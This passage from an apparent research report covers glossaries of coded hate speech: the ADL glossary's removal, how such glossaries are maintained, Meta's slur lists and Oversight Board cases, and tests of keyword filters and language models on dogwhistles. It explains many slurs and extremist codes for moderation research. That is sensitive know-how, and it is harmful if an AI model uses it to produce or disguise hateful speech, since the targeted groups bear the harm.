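The ADL's *Glossary of Extremism and Hate* had nearly 900 terms when it launched, according to HSToday, and the ADL promised regular updates. The glossary also had a category for people, with an entry on Alek Minassian, who carried out a deadly vehicle attack in Canada in 2018, and entries on organisations, including Turning Point USA, the conservative student group founded by Charlie Kirk.

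After a gunman killed Kirk in September 2025, screenshots of the Turning Point entry spread on social media. Jewish Insider's *ADL deletes Glossary of Extremism under pressure from conservatives* reports that Elon Musk called the ADL's descriptions of the group "deeply wrong" and demanded an immediate change. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida accused the ADL of labelling people a hate group merely because it disagreed with them. The ADL revised the entry, but on 29 September Musk called the ADL a hate group over its entry on Christian Identity, which JTA explains is a small extremist movement distinct from Christianity. The next day the ADL took down the whole glossary.

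The ADL said a growing number of entries were outdated and that people had "intentionally misrepresented and misused" others. Its full statement, reproduced in The Post Millennial's *ADL RETIRES its Glossary of Extremism 'effective immediately'*, adds that its experts had developed more comprehensive resources and that it wanted to present its research more effectively. The statement doesn't mention Turning Point or Musk. Outdated entries don't explain why the ADL removed the whole glossary at once on that day, though they may well have been a real problem.

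The critics' main complaint was that the ADL had presented ordinary conservative activism as extremism. An opinion piece in Human Events, quoted by The Post Millennial, argued that the glossary deliberately portrayed the groups it listed as intending harm. Other critics accused the ADL of treating left-wing militants more gently. According to JTA, the entry noted that Turning Point said it rejected white nationalism, but also that it attracted white nationalist members. An ADL spokesperson told Jewish Insider that inclusion did not make a group extremist and that Turning Point was not an extremist group. The spokesperson thereby partly conceded the critics' point. Readers who find an organisation in a glossary of extremism and hate will assume that the ADL considers it extremist, whatever they read in the introduction.

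The day after the ADL removed the glossary, FBI director Kash Patel ended the bureau's partnership with the organization, according to Axios' *Kash Patel cuts FBI ties with Anti-Defamation League* (2025). Patel did not explain the timing, and the FBI did not answer when Axios asked whether the decision was connected to the criticism. The ADL kept a separate, revised article about Turning Point. In May 2026, the ADL's website menu still listed its database of hate symbols but no glossary.

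Users lost the vocabulary because of a dispute about one organisation, Turning Point USA. A glossary limited to expressions would still have critics, but its compilers would not have to defend judgements about organisations. Compilers who also want to document people and groups should publish that work separately, so that either publication can continue if the other has to close.

### The state of other glossaries

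The Allen Institute for AI's glossary had 340 entries in late December 2025, the same number as in 2023. The newest example among the entries at the start of the list dates from August 2022. Some explanations are also out of date. The one for a code based on American crime statistics uses 2019 arrest figures to state what the number should "currently" be. The coded meanings may all still be right, but the glossary is unlikely to include terms from the past few years.

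AJC has continued to add to Translate Hate. The American University team reports that the glossary grew from 46 terms in February 2021 to 70 by 2024, but AJC's own count is 59 terms and themes. AJC may have removed or merged some entries, or the two counts may treat variants differently. Users can't tell which from the totals, but they could from a dated list of changes.

RationalWiki's pages can change at any time, but the wiki software keeps an edit history, so users can cite the exact revision they consulted. The last documented group sessions for adding slurs to Tattle's list took place in April 2024.

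### A maintenance routine

A glossary needs an owner, and its front page should name that person or team and give a plan for what happens if they leave or the money runs out. Institutions are usually safer owners than individual researchers, whose funding often ends with a project, but Hatebase and the ADL's glossary both had organisations behind them and still closed. The owner should therefore promise notice before closing, for example six months, so that users have time to save a copy and find a replacement.

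Every entry needs the date when the compiler added it, the date of the last check and the date of its newest example. If someone checked an entry last month but the newest example is from 2017, the term may have fallen out of use. A quarterly check of the terms that produce the most matches and a yearly check of the rest would be a reasonable start. Attacks, elections and other major events call for an extra check, since they can produce new codes within days.

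Whenever the contents change, the owner should publish a new version with a number and a list of changes. Using cases from this section, an invented list might look like this:

| Version | Entry | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | jogger | Added | New coded use since 2020 |
| 1.2 | globalist (Swedish) | Two meanings added | Survey found anti-nationalist and elite targets |
| 1.3 | Willie Horton | Retired from filters, with 1988 as the period of coded use | Later speakers mostly outside the original in-group |

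If a glossary has version numbers, a platform can record which version it used for each decision. If a user appeals in June against a removal in March, the reviewer can look up the entry as it stood in March and see whether the compilers have since corrected it. Researchers also need version numbers, because a rise in matches between two years may only mean that the glossary grew.

Retiring an entry is better than deleting it. The filter stops searching for the term, but the explanation stays available to historians, reviewers of old posts and anyone who sees the term come back. If an entry was wrong from the beginning, the owner should instead mark it as withdrawn and give the reason, so that people who copied it know to remove it from their own lists.

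Each version should also go to an archive that the owner does not control, such as a university repository. An archived copy would have kept the vocabulary available to researchers after the ADL's decision. It would also have preserved the disputed entries about people, which is another reason to keep those entries separate. The archive should hold the terms and explanations but not contributors' contact details or private posts.

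The glossary needs a licence that sets out whether others may copy, change and republish it. Without one, a group that wants to continue the work after the owner disappears may have no legal right to republish the explanations. A licence can also require users to name the version they used and to keep the warnings that some terms have harmless meanings. Contributors should agree to the licence before they begin.

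### Open publication or restricted access

Publishing a glossary openly lets outsiders correct it and lets people whose posts are removed see why. It also makes the glossary more likely to survive, because copies exist in many places. But users of a code may replace it once they know that outsiders understand it, and newcomers may learn the code from the glossary. Critics may also circulate an entry without its context, as the ADL complained. Language models may also be trained on the published glossary, and it would then no longer be a fair test of whether they can work out the terms' meanings themselves.

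*IYKYK*, the study of extremist slang, offers its models and datasets only to verified researchers who request them. This restriction makes sense for new terms and for posts by identifiable people, but applied to a whole glossary it would exclude journalists, teachers, small platforms and many of the people whom the terms target. People who use a code already know it, so secrecy mainly keeps it from everyone else. Boholm and colleagues argue similarly that people who want to manipulate political debate can do so without research on dogwhistles, while the public benefits from understanding how the manipulation works.

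Publishing a coded term can lead users to replace it sooner, but this effect is hard to measure because users also abandon terms that become stale or that a platform bans. Open publication seems clearly better for terms that newspapers and advocacy groups have already explained, since the extra risk is small. Compilers could hold back newly discovered terms for a few months while they check the evidence, and share them with moderators in the meantime. They could also keep a small set of entries private for testing language models. If a platform acts against someone because of a private entry, however, it should show that person the entry, because they can't contest the alleged meaning without knowing what it is.

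## Platform rules and filters built on listed terms

Before its makers retired it, Hatebase suggested that companies download its vocabulary and use it as a keyword filter for users' posts. A company that does this also has to decide what to do with a post that matches, since the same match could lead it to blur the comment for one reader or close the writer's account.

### How matching works

1. **Normalise the text.** The program converts capitals to lower case and replaces different encodings of a character with a single one. It has to treat the glossary in the same way, or the two won't match. Many programs also strip out punctuation, which would delete the antisemitic triple parentheses.
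2. **Reduce words to base forms.** "Globalists" becomes "globalist". A stemmer does this quickly by cutting off endings according to fixed rules, but it can merge unrelated words. The widely used Porter stemmer turns both "universe" and "university" into "univers".
3. **Match the surface forms.** The program looks for each listed form as a whole word or phrase. If it searched for any string of letters, "goy" would match the painter Goya. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program first has to work out where each word begins and ends.
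4. **Resolve overlaps.** "The cosmopolitan elite" matches both "cosmopolitan" and "cosmopolitan elite". Programs usually keep the longer match, so that the post counts once and the reviewer sees the more specific explanation. Developers can use the same rule to protect harmless phrases. If they list "Cosmopolitan magazine" as an exception, it overrides the shorter match.
5. **Act on the match.** The program records which entry matched, where in the post it did so and which version of the glossary was in use. It then hides the post, queues it for review or removes it.

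None of these steps accounts for what the writer meant, but it is easy to explain why the filter flagged a post. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) notes that explanations matter in the European Union, where a hateful post can lead to punishment and the writer may need to contest a mistake.

### Why the share of coded uses matters

In a hypothetical set of one million posts, 2,000 are coded hate. A glossary's terms appear in 10,000 of the posts, and 500 of those use the terms in the coded sense.

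| | Coded hate | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed term | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Contains no listed term | 1,500 | 988,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,000 posts the filter flags, 500 are hateful, so its precision is 5%. There are 2,000 hateful posts in total, so its recall is 25%. Precision is low even though the filter flags fewer than 1% of harmless posts, because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 499 to 1.

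Better disambiguation would solve only part of the problem. If reviewers cleared all 9,500 false alarms without a mistake, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 25% because nobody would have reviewed the other 1,500 hateful posts. If the compilers added terms as ambiguous as the old ones, finding another 500 hateful posts would mean flagging 10,000 more posts in total.

The precision of a one-term filter is the share of matching posts that use the term in its hateful sense. The next table uses invented shares and assumes that a term appears in 10,000 posts and that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each.

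| Share of hateful uses | Kind of term | Hateful posts | False alarms | Review time per hateful post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A slur with no other meaning | 9,000 | 1,000 | 33 seconds |
| 50% | A word with two common uses | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 minute |
| 5% | The mixed list above | 500 | 9,500 | 10 minutes |
| 0.1% | An ordinary word such as "bankers" | 10 | 9,990 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

A filter that deletes every match would remove one harmless post for every nine hateful ones in the first row, and 999 harmless posts for every hateful one in the last row. Sending the "bankers" posts to reviewers instead would waste more than a working day of their time for each hateful post.

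An ordinary word can be usable in a filter that also requires a second signal. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 "bankers" posts also contain another antisemitic term from the glossary, and these 50 include eight of the ten hateful posts. A filter that required both terms would have a precision of 16%. That is still far too low to justify deleting every match, but a reviewer could read all 50 posts in 25 minutes.

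### The 2017 study of Hatebase's terms

The table's 90% figure for slurs may be too high. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, which led them to 33,458 users. They collected 85.4 million tweets from those users' timelines, drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term, and had people read them.

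At least three paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive language that was not hate speech, or neither. They were told that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The majority labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive, and 16.6% neither. The workers agreed unanimously on hate speech for 1.3%. Some tweets in the "neither" group had entered the sample because Hatebase listed "charlie" and "bird".

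The figure of 5% depends on what the readers counted as hate speech. They tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, so a platform that counts misogynistic insults as hate speech would get a higher figure from the same tweets. Davidson and colleagues mention a comparable study with a figure of 11.6% and think their own stricter definition explains the difference. Since every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, the study can't show how much hate speech the list missed.

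Davidson and colleagues also trained a classifier on the tweets. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. The overall score was high mainly because most of the tweets belonged to the offensive category, which was easier to recognise. The researchers advised anyone who had to use a word list to choose a small, precise one over a large one, and published a shortened version of the Hatebase list.

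Later researchers used the labelled tweets to train other detectors. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, counts 1,430 hateful tweets among the 24,783 that Davidson and colleagues released, or 5.8%. Such labels can be biased. In 2019 Davidson and other researchers examined five sets of tweets annotated for hate speech or abuse. According to *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021), they found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled abusive. A classifier that replaces a word list may therefore keep some of the list's errors and make them harder to inspect.

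### Recurring false alarms

Many false alarms come from a term's ordinary meaning. One example is "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to remove every post that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. According to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation, Meta believed that "shaheed" had probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board found that the ban restricted speech disproportionately. In July 2024 Meta agreed to allow the word unless the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024). This rule is about terrorism rather than hate speech, but the same remedy, requiring a second signal before removing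 a post, suits the term "bankers".

Reclaimed uses are another frequent source of error. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts from 2025 that Meta removed and later restored. In one, a drag queen on a Greek podcast described herself with a slur for gay men. In another, a Facebook user in Ecuador affectionately called a friend "my cholo", a word also used to demean Indigenous and mestizo people. In a third, a white rapper in a rap battle answered a Black rapper's lyrics by substituting "cracker" for the N-word. Only one of the five posts was in English. Meta admitted all five mistakes only after the Board asked about them.

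These errors can cost people money. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, an American performer explained that posts like the one Meta had removed helped bring in bookings. In *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), Meta acknowledged a similar mistake with a Brazilian post about older lesbian couples. Although these selected cases can't establish how often Meta makes such mistakes, they show that it was still making them in several languages years after the Board first objected.

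Referential use causes trouble because people have to mention a term to explain or condemn it. In 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab countries posted pictures of insulting Arabic words, with a caption saying the aim was to reclaim their power. Moderators took the post down, put it back and took it down again. All of them spoke fluent Arabic, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The Oversight Board called the removal a clear error because Meta's rules allowed both reclaimed use and quotation to raise awareness. In the 2017 study, some human readers made the same kind of mistake when they labelled a tweet as hateful although it called for a boycott over the team name "Redskins".

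Dialect overlaps with reclaimed use, but a speaker may use a word out of habit rather than to make a point. Davidson and colleagues found that many tweets wrongly classified as hateful quoted rap lyrics or contained a variant of the N-word that some African Americans use in everyday conversation. A rule that allows slurs only when the writer's positive intention is clear does little for people who are just talking to friends. This evidence is older than the evidence about reclaimed slurs, and current systems may handle dialect better or worse.

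### Meta's slur lists

Meta keeps a separate slur list for each market, meaning a region or community, because a word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another with the same language. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, regional teams study how people use a word, consult news reports and academic work, and assess at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy teams then compare the evidence with Meta's rules. Staff audit the lists every year.

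Fifty posts are enough to reject a word like "bankers", since hardly any of them would be hateful, but they are weaker evidence for accepting a word. Even if all 50 posts were hostile and the sample was random, up to about 6% of the word's uses could still be harmless, or 60,000 posts for a word that appears in a million. Meta's explanation doesn't include how its teams choose the 50 posts or what share has to be hostile.

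The explanation, from August 2022, defines a slur as an inherently offensive word used as an insult for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. The current rule, in Meta's *Hateful conduct*, defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" because of such a characteristic. It allows people to use slurs to condemn or report on hateful speech, to describe themselves or to empower their group, if their intention is clear. If it isn't, Meta may remove the post. According to the 2022 page, reviewers also lean towards treating a slur as a violation when they lack context. Meta has the opposite policy for attacks on part of a group. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), updated in June 2025, Meta says it leaves a post up when it is unclear whether the attack covers more than half of the group.

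A case from Kenya shows what can happen when a list doesn't keep up with how people use a word. "Tugeges" comes from a Kikuyu expression for someone who stares in confusion. During Kenya's 2022 elections, people used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought had voted without thinking. Meta added it to the slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024, defining it as an insult for intellectual disability combined with the name of the Kikuyu. In February 2025, a Facebook user wrote that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges". Meta's software automatically removed the comment and gave the user a strike, which can lead to account restrictions.

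The user appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the moderator had followed Meta's guidance correctly, but the list itself was wrong. By then many Kenyans were using the word for anyone who followed a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity. Meta took it off the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. In its decision, published that December, the Board described Meta's slur list as "essentially a banned word list" and asked Meta to consult people in each country before adding to it.

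Meta had reasons for caution in Kenya, where ethnic hate speech contributed to the violence that killed about 1,200 people after the 2007 election. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on automation for hateful conduct and more on users' reports, but it kept automatic removal for countries in crisis and also used it in Kenya ahead of the 2027 elections. The Board accepted early preparation for an election but warned that automatic enforcement can suppress political speech. Words are most likely to acquire new political uses during times of political tension, so yearly audits may be too slow. Meta says it does additional audits around elections and crises.

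A list can also be too short. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) describes a meme about migration in which a Polish far-right alliance used "murzyn", a word for a Black person. The meme received about 170,000 views and ten users reported it, but Meta left it up because the word was not on its Polish list. Meta had considered adding the word in 2023 but decided against it, partly because it had once been neutral and partly because a filter might catch similar words by mistake. Polish nouns change their endings, so a filter has to recognise forms such as "murzynów" without matching unrelated words. A well-tested list of the word's forms might solve this matching problem.

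Most of the Board considered "murzyn" a slur, citing Polish dictionaries, a 2020 warning from the Polish Language Council and the views of Black people in Poland. A minority wanted clearer evidence that the word inherently intimidates people. In June 2025 Meta said it had begun a formal assessment and would involve outside groups earlier in its audits, but it did not promise to add the word.

In February 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up two posts that used emojis to target Black people. The Board recommended that Meta audit the training data for its automated systems and watch for hateful emojis around major sporting events. A filter that listed an animal emoji as a slur would also catch many posts about animals.

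Meta's published accuracy figures don't settle how well the slur lists work, because they don't show how often the lists lead to mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, so there could still be many mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Meta put it above 87% on Instagram, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*, so up to 13% of removals were wrong. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish accuracy results for its hate speech rules that could be compared across languages. Meta had not done so by June 2026.

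### "Zionist" as a proxy

Meta treats some words as proxies, which means that it applies its rules as if the writer had named the protected group. Before July 2024, it treated "Zionist" as a proxy for Jewish or Israeli people in only two situations: when a post compared Zionists to rats, and when the context made clear that the writer meant Jews or Israelis. Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) extended this to posts that are not explicitly about the political movement and that

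- claim that Zionists run the world or control the media;
- compare them to pigs, filth or vermin;
- call for physical harm to them;
- deny their existence; or
- mock them for having a disease.

This rule would prohibit "Zionists control the media" but allow criticism of Zionism as a political movement. A filter that only matches the word "Zionist" can't apply the rule, because a violation depends on what the rest of the sentence says. The list of accusations is more like the concept-based glossaries than a list of slurs.

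The phrase "Zionists run the media", which Becker gives as an example from the evidence his project shared with Meta, closely matches the first item in Meta's list. In its announcement, Meta does not mention the project but says it consulted 145 people and organisations, reviewed academic literature and studied posts on its own platforms. Becker's evidence may well have helped, but Meta could have arrived at the same rule from other evidence.

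Many of the people Meta consulted regarded "Zionist" as a substitute for "Jew" or "Israeli", especially alongside old conspiracy theories, while many others took it to mean supporters of an ideology or of the Israeli government. 7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights organisation, objected in a joint statement with Jewish Voice for Peace and other groups that the change would probably increase confusion between a political ideology and Jewish or Israeli identity. Requiring a particular kind of attack partly addresses this objection, but it still applies to enforcement, since Meta says that its reviewers and software often have limited context. Meta also left open how to treat claims such as "Zionists are war criminals", which may refer to a government or an army, and asked the Board for advice.

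In October 2026, Meta's hateful conduct rule did not mention "Zionist". It stated only that Meta sometimes treats words as "frequently used proxies" for protected characteristics, depending on local nuance. The rule still prohibited claims that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions. However, it no longer listed denying a group's existence as a prohibited attack on any group, although this had been on the 2024 list for "Zionists". Meta should publish the proxies it recognises and the conditions attached to each, so that users can tell which parts of the 2024 announcement still apply.

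### Filters for volunteers and individual users

Communities can set stricter rules than the platform that hosts them. Reddit's AutoModerator has long let volunteer moderators write rules that report, hold or remove posts containing listed words. Volunteers who know a forum well can choose terms that would be too ambiguous to filter across a whole platform. For example, a forum that white supremacists keep raiding could reasonably hold every post containing "1488", even though the number might appear only as a year on a local history forum.

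*Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that change only what one user sees. Ordinary word filters require the user to think of every insulting term and type in every variant. FilterBuddy reduces this work by generating variants, importing lists for particular groups and letting users share their lists. People who import a list also import its mistakes, so they should be able to see the explanation for each entry and switch off any entry.

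Luther and colleagues surveyed 40 activists in Germany, all of whom had experienced hate speech, in three rounds about the controls they would want on Instagram. The activists gave priority to controls for conversations, such as comments, and for feeds that an algorithm selects. They were more interested in entering their own filter words for conversations, where they knew what kind of abuse to expect. In every part of the app, they wanted to be able to check what the filter had done and reverse it. These activists don't represent all users, but they are the kind of people most likely to need such a filter.

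Tattle's browser plugin, Uli, lets users hide listed slurs in Indian languages. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the discussions that shaped the tool described fatigue as their main reaction to online hate speech. Hiding slurs can spare users some of that fatigue, even if the filter misses subtler abuse. The list doesn't have to match a platform's rules, because other people can still see the post. A user can hide a slur that the platform allows, or a word that is insulting only in some contexts.

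A classifier could in principle recognise abuse that contains no listed term. Vaidya and colleagues ran a competition to build one from Tattle's labelled tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Nine teams registered but only two submitted systems, and the better one reached an F1 of 0.616 for gendered abuse. Those systems used older kinds of neural network, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. It helps explain why a list of slurs was a practical choice for a small organisation at the time.

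### What a bare match can justify

The more an action affects people who didn't choose the filter, the more evidence a platform needs before taking it. The following recommendations apply to matches that nobody has read in context.

| Action | Is a match enough? | Appeal or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring a post for one user | Yes, if the user chose the list | The user can reveal the post and edit the list |
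| Asking the writer to reconsider before posting | Yes, for terms that are mostly hateful | The writer can post anyway |
| Queueing a post for review while it stays visible | Yes, if reviewers can handle the number of matches | None unless the reviewer acts; then as for removal |
| Holding a post until someone has read it | Only in small communities, for adverts or during a short emergency | Automatic release after a fixed time |
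| Removing a post | No, for any term with a harmless, reclaimed or referential use | A new reviewer, who can also question the entry |
| Giving a strike or disabling an account | No | As for removal, with a full reversal if the appeal succeeds |

Rules for adverts can be simpler than those for ordinary posts. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for advertisers bans slurs in any context, including the reclaimed and referential uses that Meta permits in ordinary posts. Someone still has to check that the word is a slur in that advert and not, for example, the name of a person called Charlie. Rejecting an advert delays the advertiser but doesn't take away an audience the advert had already reached.

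Hardly any term meets the test for automatic removal. 1488 comes close, but journalists and teachers have to write it to explain it. Account names are harder to judge than they may look, because they are short and give little context. In December 2026 the Oversight Board announced, in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a review of an Instagram account that Meta had disabled. The account had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. The picture supports a hostile reading of the name, but a filter that checked only the name would treat someone who had reclaimed the slur in the same way.

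After seeing the entry that led to a post's removal, its writer should be able to say on the appeal form that they were quoting the term, describing themselves or using its ordinary meaning. Meta now lets users add context to an appeal, but in June 2026 the Board still rated its recommendation on this as only partly implemented because Meta had not said which countries and languages had the feature. Meta was also still considering whether to prioritize such appeals for human review.

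Whoever hears the appeal also has to know how people speak the language locally. Saxena, of Hatebase, told the Internet Health Report that platforms may lack this expertise even when a case moves beyond automated checks. The Arabic case showed that fluency isn't always enough. The Board recommended translating Meta's internal guidance into Arabic, but Meta declined, saying in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* that all its reviewers are fluent in English and that translations of such fast-changing guidance could lag behind. A glossary entry with examples of reclaimed and referential use in the local language would take less work to keep up to date.

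After the Kenyan case, the Board asked Meta to give users a chance to correct a post themselves. Meta replied in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) that users can already erase a first strike by completing a short course. More than 80% of those who started it in early 2025 finished it. The course is useful for people who broke a rule without knowing it, but it is a poor substitute for an appeal when the user, as in the Kenyan case, broke no rule that the Board considered valid. It would have taught that user to avoid a word they were entitled to use.

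Finally, an appeal must be able to change the list. The Kenyan user's first appeal failed because the moderator could judge the comment only against the existing entry. A reviewer who doubts an entry should be able to send the case to whoever maintains the list and suspend automatic action on that term in the meantime. If the maintainers withdraw the entry, the platform can use its record of matches to find other posts it removed for the same reason, restore them and cancel the strikes. Meta has promised to act on identical content in the same context as the Kenyan comment, but only where this is "technically and operationally possible".

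## How well detectors recognise coded terms without a glossary

Classifiers and language models learn from large collections of text, so unlike keyword filters, they may recognise a coded term that nobody has listed. If a model already explains "cosmopolitan elite" correctly, a glossary entry for the phrase adds little except a source that a reviewer can cite. Entries are most useful for terms that the model misses or misinterprets.

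### Toxicity scores from Perspective

Perspective API is a service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores comments for websites and researchers. It estimates how likely a reader is to perceive an attribute such as toxicity in a text, and gives the estimate as a number between 0 and 1.

In a 2023 paper, Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, the set of tests for hate speech detectors, each with a gap for the name of a group. They filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dogwhistles and ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective. On average, the sentences with dogwhistles scored lower for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity than those with group names or slurs. This was true for racist, antisemitic and transphobic dogwhistles.

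The slurs, especially the antisemitic ones, also scored lower on average than the ordinary group names. Sentences with the N-word almost always scored higher than the same sentences with "Black", but Perspective gave lower scores to some other slurs, including a highly derogatory one for Jews. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised these words as names for groups. Some of the low scores for dogwhistles may have the same cause, since a detector can miss a word because it is rare, whether or not anyone meant to disguise it.

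The templates are hateful whatever word fills the gap, but real coded posts are often milder and would have given Perspective even fewer cues. Perspective also predicts how readers will react, and most readers belong to the out-group. A low score can therefore correctly predict their reaction to a coded sentence and still mislead a moderator.

Becker reports a similar problem with real comments. In published studies, about three-quarters of antisemitic comments scored below Perspective's toxicity thresholds. Perspective also scored comments too high when they mentioned an identity, whatever the commenter's attitude to it, so platforms that relied on it could flag members of targeted groups for talking about themselves.

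These results will soon be of historical interest only. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity service. Researchers will also lose a widely used standard of comparison. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that depends on such shared tools.

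### What GPT-3 could explain and name

Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for the coded meanings of 480 words, phrases and emojis from their glossary, using 12 different prompts for each. Some prompts began with a general definition of a dogwhistle, and some included the word "secretly", as in "secretly means". Mendelsohn then read all 5,760 answers. The table gives the share that contained the right coded meaning.

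| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dogwhistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition of a dogwhistle | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The definition explained what dogwhistles are, not what the tested term meant, so GPT-3 must have learned many of the meanings during training. But it seldom gave them unless the prompt hinted that the term had a hidden meaning. A moderation system can't safely include that hint with every post, because the model might then find hidden meanings in harmless ones. The test can't show how often this would happen, since every term in it was a dogwhistle.

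GPT-3 gave the right meaning at least once for 80.3% of the dogwhistles. It was right in 56.0% of its answers about formal/offline terms but only 29.4% of those about informal/online terms. Among the larger groups of terms, it did worst on transphobic ones.

In another test, the researchers asked GPT-3 to list dogwhistles itself. Over many attempts, it named 153 of the glossary's 340 terms (45%), including 69.4% of the formal terms and 12.9% of the informal ones. The only glossary symbol it produced was the antisemitic triple parentheses. Among formal terms, it named 80.3% of the racist ones but only 44.8% of the transphobic ones.

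The researchers also read the answers that GPT-3 gave most often and judged whether they were dogwhistles. On average, 66.8% were, ranging from 50% for prompts about transphobia to 91.3% for prompts that named no group. Many of the wrong answers were openly hateful claims about a group, which aren't coded. Others were phrases that often accompany prejudice, such as "I'm not racist but...".

The 45% figure depends on the glossary, which served as the answer key and has gaps. The compilers worked from wikis, articles and academic papers, and GPT-3 had probably trained on many of the same pages. Codes that nobody had exposed would be missing from both the glossary and those pages. If there were another 340 such codes and GPT-3 could name none of them, its true recall would be 22.5%.

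Mendelsohn and colleagues also gave GPT-4 five real examples and asked it to find the dogwhistle in each. It correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner city". In a third example, it noticed the transphobia but missed the hashtag that signalled it. In a tweet by J.K. Rowling, it picked out the coded symbol and linked it to the women's suffrage movement, but missed its transphobic meaning. The last example contained "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 concluded that the message was white supremacist but invented a false reason. Five examples are too few to measure accuracy, but the last one shows that a detector can reach the right verdict with an explanation that would not hold up if the user appealed.

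### Finding the coded word in a sentence

Kruk and colleagues ran a larger test in 2024, before they built the Silent Signals dataset. They chose 100 sentences from Reddit, Congress and the Allen Institute's glossary. Fifty contained a dogwhistle, 25 used a listed word in its ordinary sense, and 25 contained no listed word. They gave four language models a general definition of a dogwhistle and asked whether each sentence contained one and, if so, which words were the dogwhistle and what it meant. They ran the test with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

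For comparison, the researchers recruited 62 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected 720 answers from them. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for these crowdworkers and the two strongest models.

| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a dogwhistle is present | 64.8 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 80.0 | 88.3 |
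| Identify it | 33.6 | 48.0 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| Define it | 29.7 | 37.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 73.5 |

When given no examples, GPT-4 scored less than half as high on defining dogwhistles as on detecting them. Models often correctly flagged a sentence as containing a dogwhistle but then picked out other provocative wording. A platform that looked only at the yes-or-no answer would overestimate how well the model could identify and define the term. A reviewer who received the model's explanation might look up the wrong word.

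The crowdworkers did badly even though they had an easier task than the models, choosing terms and definitions from a list of seven options. Kruk and colleagues' claim that every model beat them is nearly right, but Mixtral, an open model, scored slightly below them at noticing dogwhistles when it was given no examples (an F1 of 61.9 against 64.8). These models recognised codes better than ordinary members of the public did, but the researchers did not test them against specialists.

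All the coded examples used single-word terms from the glossary, so the test left out any term the glossary lacks. Half the sentences contained a dogwhistle, so the models' precision would be lower on a real platform, where coded posts are rare.

### Slang from two extremist forums

Most of the glossary's terms are in fairly wide use. *IYKYK* tested much more obscure vocabulary from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. A program picked out 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Doctoral researchers who study these groups accepted 1,401 of the Incels words and 399 of the Stormfront words as part of the group's language.

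The study then tested seven open models on the same decisions. Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Much of the difference arose because Incels users reuse a few word parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which a model can recognise without understanding the whole word. When the researchers left out 570 such words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

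Recognising group slang is also different from recognising hate, since a term like "gymcel" can appear in ordinary advice about exercise. Other terms are far more serious. In one post, "roping" meant suicide and "going ER" meant committing a mass murder aimed at women, but Llama translated the first as forming romantic relationships and the second as extreme distress. A moderator relying on that translation would have missed both meanings.

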